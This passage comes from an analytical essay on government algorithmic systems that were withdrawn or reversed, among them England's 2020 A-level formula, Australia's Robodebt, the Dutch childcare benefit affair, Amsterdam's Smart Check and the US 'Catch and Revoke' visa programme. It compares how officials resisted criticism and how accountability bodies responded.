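| The agency's own concerns about privacy or fairness | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a public body | 12 | 20% |

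Systems were changed or withdrawn for an average of 2.4 reasons each. In Los Angeles, for example, a coalition of residents campaigned against two police programs for predicting crime and called for the police inspector general to review them. The inspector general found a range of problems, and the police stopped using one program in 2019 and the other in 2020. These counts of reasons can't show whether the protest or the review mattered more, or whether the review would have happened without the protest.

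Some of the categories are also broader than they sound. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were legal challenges, including the Houston teachers' case, and eight succeeded. Eighteen of the 61 entries were pre-emptive bans, many in places where the police may never have used the technology. Of the remaining 43 systems, 31 were in use when the agency stopped them, nine had reached a pilot, and three were still in development.

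Redden and colleagues' search probably exaggerates the role of the press, because cancellations that newspapers covered are easier to find. Suppose the search found 80% of the cancellations with critical coverage and only 20% of the others. The 24 it found with coverage would then represent 30 real cancellations, and the 37 without would represent 185, so the press would have played a part in 14% of cancellations instead of 39%. These detection rates are invented, but the researchers acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. They also did not look for systems that survived similar criticism, so the study can't show how often criticism leads to cancellation.

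Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and stopped after two years under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. In 2017 the state passed a law requiring staff to assess fraud manually. The change was very likely an improvement, because the program had wrongly accused thousands of people. Where a program's record is less clear, someone would have to compare its decisions with those of the staff who replaced it to tell whether cancelling it improved decisions.

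### England's A-level grades

In 2020 England cancelled its A-levels, the exams on which most university places depend, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, instead calculated grades with a formula that used each school's past results in a subject, teachers' rankings of their current students, and students' earlier exam results. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in chemistry, that year's best chemistry student was unlikely to get it, however good she was. For very small classes, Ofqual relied on teachers' own grades, which tended to be generous, and private schools had more of these classes.

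Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, according to Pamuk, and good students at large state schools lost the most. (Ofqual counted grades, not students. About 280,000 grades, or 39%, were below the teachers' assessments.)

Students and their teachers found the fault on the day the results came out. Each student could compare her grade with the one her teachers had expected. They did not need to know how the formula worked to see that something had gone wrong.

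Before the results, officials had defended the formula as a way to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. Scotland abandoned a similar method two days before England published its grades, but the English education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept defending England's and ruled out a reversal, which was defensive bolstering. Four days after results day, he apologised and let students keep the higher of the formula's grade and their teachers' grade. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant in the education department left their posts.

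Pamuk argues that the government's explanation of its aims and design choices helped the public trace the unfair pattern to particular officials. That is plausible for the pattern across schools, which no student could see from her own results. But the explanation may have done little to speed up the reversal, since hundreds of thousands of people could already see the gap between two grades. Pamuk also argues that the formula broke no law, but the government changed course before any court tested this.

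The reversal changed a great many decisions, but it is unclear how far it improved them, because nobody sat the exams that could have shown which set of grades was more accurate. Strong students at schools with weak records were no longer marked down because of earlier students' results. However, a student's grade now depended on how generous her teachers had been, and the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third.

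### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was a scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used it to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this. This included A$11,500 that the benefits agency took without warning from a former nurse in 2017, emptying her bank account although she had agreed to a payment plan.

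Robodebt's error was to average income. A person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a full year, and Robodebt spread the total evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and claims benefits for the 13 fortnights when she has no work. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She then appears to have failed to report A$13,000 earned while on benefits, and she has to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips that are several years old.

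#### What officials knew before it began

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, later found that officials knew about the fault before the scheme began, according to a summary by the Attorney-General's Department (2023). In 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The same year, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits and had proposed the scheme, compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. The two amounts differed in just over 95% of cases.

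Officials at Human Services responded to these objections by changing only the proposal's wording. They removed the references to averaging and to the need for new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet in March 2015 said that there would be no change to how the government assessed income or calculated overpayments. Ministers were an audience that could have stopped the scheme, but the document they received no longer contained the objections that might have led them to do so.

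Human Services then tested the process on 2,600 people. About 60% did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a report on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors that the process could not collect the information it needed to calculate a debt properly. A year later she wrote to the head of the department, who the commission found had failed to engage with her concerns.

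#### What they said after exposure

Public criticism grew quickly from December 2016, as recipients compared their letters and organised the Not My Debt campaign. The commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. According to the Attorney-General's Department, ministers and officials chose to "double down" instead. They repeated that they had not changed how they assessed income and that they used averaging only as a last resort. Nobody critically evaluated these standard lines, because the people who approved them mainly wanted to end the bad publicity.

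The government and its critics also argued over the error rate. About 80% of the letters the government sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% errors, which the department denied. Both sides were using a poor measure, because the 80% included letters that ended in a wrong debt.

The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, made changes in early 2017. He required a staff member to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The department renamed the online program and suspended averaging for some cases until August. The commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he was also trying to repair its reputation. He left averaging in place, and recipients still had to disprove their debts. He also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission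 called an abuse of power.

Much of this is defensive bolstering on a large scale. Officials had publicly committed themselves to the scheme and its projected savings, and they defended it instead of recalculating a sample of debts by hand. But people who bolster usually look for reasons to believe they are right, and some officials seem to have suspected they were wrong. In January 2017, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The commission found that the permanent head stopped work on the advice because she was concerned that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. It also found that both departments acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office, and that the country lost one of its best chances to end the scheme as a result.

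Robodebt therefore continued for almost three years after the public outcry began. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the commission linked at least three deaths by suicide to the scheme. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it had not validly raised the debt of Deanna Amato, a recipient who had brought a case with help from Victoria Legal Aid. According to the financial regulator APRA (2024), the government settled a class action in 2020, reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, and apologised that June.

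#### Corrections that stayed private

Benefit recipients could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) counted the tribunal among the checks that had failed to hinder the scheme. The tribunal's first-level decisions on benefits were not public, so a person who successfully challenged the averaging method did not help the next person who received a letter. The commission's 57 recommendations include publishing such decisions when they involve important legal conclusions and requiring the department to bring significant ones to the attention of senior officials.

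The commission also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. If experts had seen the averaging rule, they could have done the A$26,000 calculation in 2015. Human Services would have learned nothing new, since it had already made a similar comparison, but the calculation would have made it much harder to maintain that nothing had changed.

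The latest findings come from the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. In March 2026, *Operation Myrtleford* found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while Human Services was preparing the proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including the former head of Human Services and Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister.

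The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, saying it lacked enough admissible evidence, partly because courts could not use key admissions made during its investigation. Bovens's definition of accountability includes both answers and consequences, and this case shows a tension between the two. The inquiry could establish what had happened using admissions that could not support a criminal charge. Its findings also came at least nine years after the conduct, too late to affect the scheme.

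### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications staff should examine, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the benefit for the entire year, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. The model helped decide which parents were suspected, but officials and a strict reading of the law led to the ruinous repayments.

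The fault came to light gradually. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the authority had stopped the benefits of many parents who used the same childcare agency. The National Ombudsman investigated the cases of 232 of these families and recommended in August 2017 that the authority compensate them. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers, and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws uncovered more cases.

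The authority had presented its approach as a fight against organised fraud but, as in Australia, one of its own lawyers disagreed. Sandra Palmen advised in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the advice aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. When parents asked for their files in 2019, the authority gave some of them documents with many pages blacked out. It was avoiding questions rather than trying to answer them, which is closer to what Australian officials did to the Ombudsman than to bolstering.

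In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. That November, a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government, the tax authority, parliament for passing a harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding it. The highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021, about three and a half years after the Ombudsman's report.

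The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent wronged in the childcare benefits scandal. An estimated 26,000 parents were eligible at the time, which implied a cost of at least €780 million, but the authorities have since recognised many more. The money could not undo the bankruptcies and family breakdowns that the parents' debts had contributed to, so correcting the decisions later was a poor substitute for making better ones in the first place.

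The study by Redden and colleagues includes another Dutch system, SyRI, which combined government data to identify possible welfare fraud. A court stopped it in 2020 because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Amsterdam's withdrawn model

Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a system that scored welfare applicants, while the childcare affair was in the news, so city officials had good reason to expect hostile questions. They consulted benefit recipients and tested the model for bias before using it.

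In March 2022, the Participation Council of benefit recipients advised the city to stop. Officials replied in effect that a fair and accurate model would justify the scoring, and went ahead. The pilot then revealed a new bias, which weakened the officials' case, and the alderman withdrew the model in November 2023.

The Council was right that the city should not use Smart Check, but its advice may not have persuaded anyone, since the city withdrew the system only after the pilot had produced new evidence. Press reports cannot have forced the decision either, because detailed accounts of the project appeared only in 2025. City officials may still have feared such reports, especially after a national government fell over a similar issue.

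There was less bolstering here than in the other cases. The city pressed on after the Council's objection and later gave a favourable account of the pilot, but it did not conceal the bias or attack its critics. One likely reason is that a pilot is a limited commitment. Stopping it did not require anyone to repay hundreds of millions of euros or admit to breaking the law.

Caseworkers resumed screening applicants, but without a clean comparison of the two methods, it is unclear whether applicants are better off.

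### "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for posts supporting Hamas and other groups it had designated as terrorist, and would revoke the visas of the students who posted them. Within six weeks, about 1,400 revocations were publicly known, according to Pamuk.

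The official reasons became less informative during this time. The government cited the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 in early decisions, but in later ones it cited only a check of criminal records, without saying what the check had found. Students did not see the evidence against them. The government also did not explain what part the tool played in the decisions, so outsiders cannot work out how many students it flagged. The 1,400 figure does not show this, because some of the later cases may have come from a separate check of criminal records.

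Pamuk lists questions that an explanation of the whole system would have to answer, including how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how many wrongful revocations they were willing to accept to catch one genuine supporter. A list of the phrases the tool looks for would be a poor substitute, because students would learn mainly which words to avoid.

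The government hardly defended individual decisions, so this was not defensive bolstering. Australian officials made claims about Robodebt that an inquiry could later compare with their files, but a reason as brief as "criminal records check" gives an audience much less to test.

In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled, in a case brought by associations of academics, that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The ruling did not depend on how any software had selected their accounts, so the associations could win a judgment against the policy without learning how the tool worked. The State Department had not withdrawn the tool by the end of that year.

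### What might explain the differences

The cases differ most in how long officials resisted changing or withdrawing the system. The table compares four factors that might explain the difference: how many people the system affected, how easily those people could see the fault, who took up their cause, and which bodies could demand answers from officials.

| Case | People affected | Visibility of the fault | Allies | Bodies able to demand answers | From public criticism to outcome |
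|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-levels | Hundreds of thousands on one day | High: two grades to compare | Teachers, parents, members of parliament | Parliament and courts, hardly needed | 4 days to reversal |
| Robodebt | More than 400,000 over four years | Low until someone explained averaging | Not My Debt, welfare groups, legal aid | Ombudsman (deceived), then a court | Almost 3 years to withdrawal |
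| Dutch childcare benefit | At least 26,000 over several years | Low: each family saw only its own debt | A lawyer, two members of parliament, two newsrooms | Ombudsman, then a parliamentary committee | About 3½ years to the government's resignation |
| Smart Check | Nearly 1,600 in a pilot | Low for applicants, high for the city | The Participation Council | City council | 20 months to withdrawal |
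| Catch and Revoke | 1,400 or more | The revocation was obvious, the reason was not | Universities, associations of academics | Federal courts | Not withdrawn by the end of 2025 |

A-level students all received their results on the same morning and had something to compare them with, which probably mattered more than how many of them there were. The number of people affected does not explain much by itself, because Robodebt affected more than 400,000 and still lasted for years. Its letters arrived over several years, and a recipient might reasonably wonder whether she had made a mistake. This fits the simulated audits, in which people who looked only at their own cases learned almost nothing about the system.

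Organised allies can't explain the differences in speed, since people had them in every case, but they may still be necessary. Without the lawyer who saw many families with the same problem, the Dutch affair might have taken much longer to reach the public.

The power to demand answers had mixed results. Ombudsmen in Australia and the Netherlands investigated in 2017, but officials in both countries resisted for at least two more years. The Australian royal commission produced by far the fullest account of any of these systems, but only after the government had stopped using the system it examined. Early scrutiny is more useful than late scrutiny by a more powerful audience, provided that officials have to give the early audience their internal documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended legally requiring public servants to help the Ombudsman with investigations and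 giving the Ombudsman another power to obtain information.

The table leaves out two explanations that may matter just as much. Reversing the A-level grades embarrassed the British government but cost it little money, whereas stopping Robodebt meant that the Australian government had to repay people and give up savings it had already promised. Officials may also resist for longer when the people complaining have little political influence. Australian ministers could present welfare recipients as people who cheated taxpayers, an attitude that the royal commission urged politicians to abandon. It would have been much harder to turn British voters against their own teenage children, and foreign students in America cannot vote. With only five cases and at least six possible explanations, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

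These cases are also well known because something went badly wrong or because journalists had unusual access. If Human Services had taken the legal advice it received in 2014 and dropped averaging, that decision would have been a clear example of discipline, but there would have been no scandal or inquiry to draw attention to it. Redden and colleagues found a few less publicized examples. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a program for predicting burglaries for several years, commissioned an independent evaluation and decided against using it. New Zealand's social development minister dropped a plan to predict child abuse after hearing criticism of it. Many similar decisions must have gone unrecorded, and leaving them out makes scrutiny look less effective than it is.

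The table also omits faults that nobody has discovered, which biases the picture in the other direction. For every system listed, either the people it harmed eventually found one another or an agency measured its errors. A program that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a year, in different towns and with a plausible letter to each, might run for decades without either happening.
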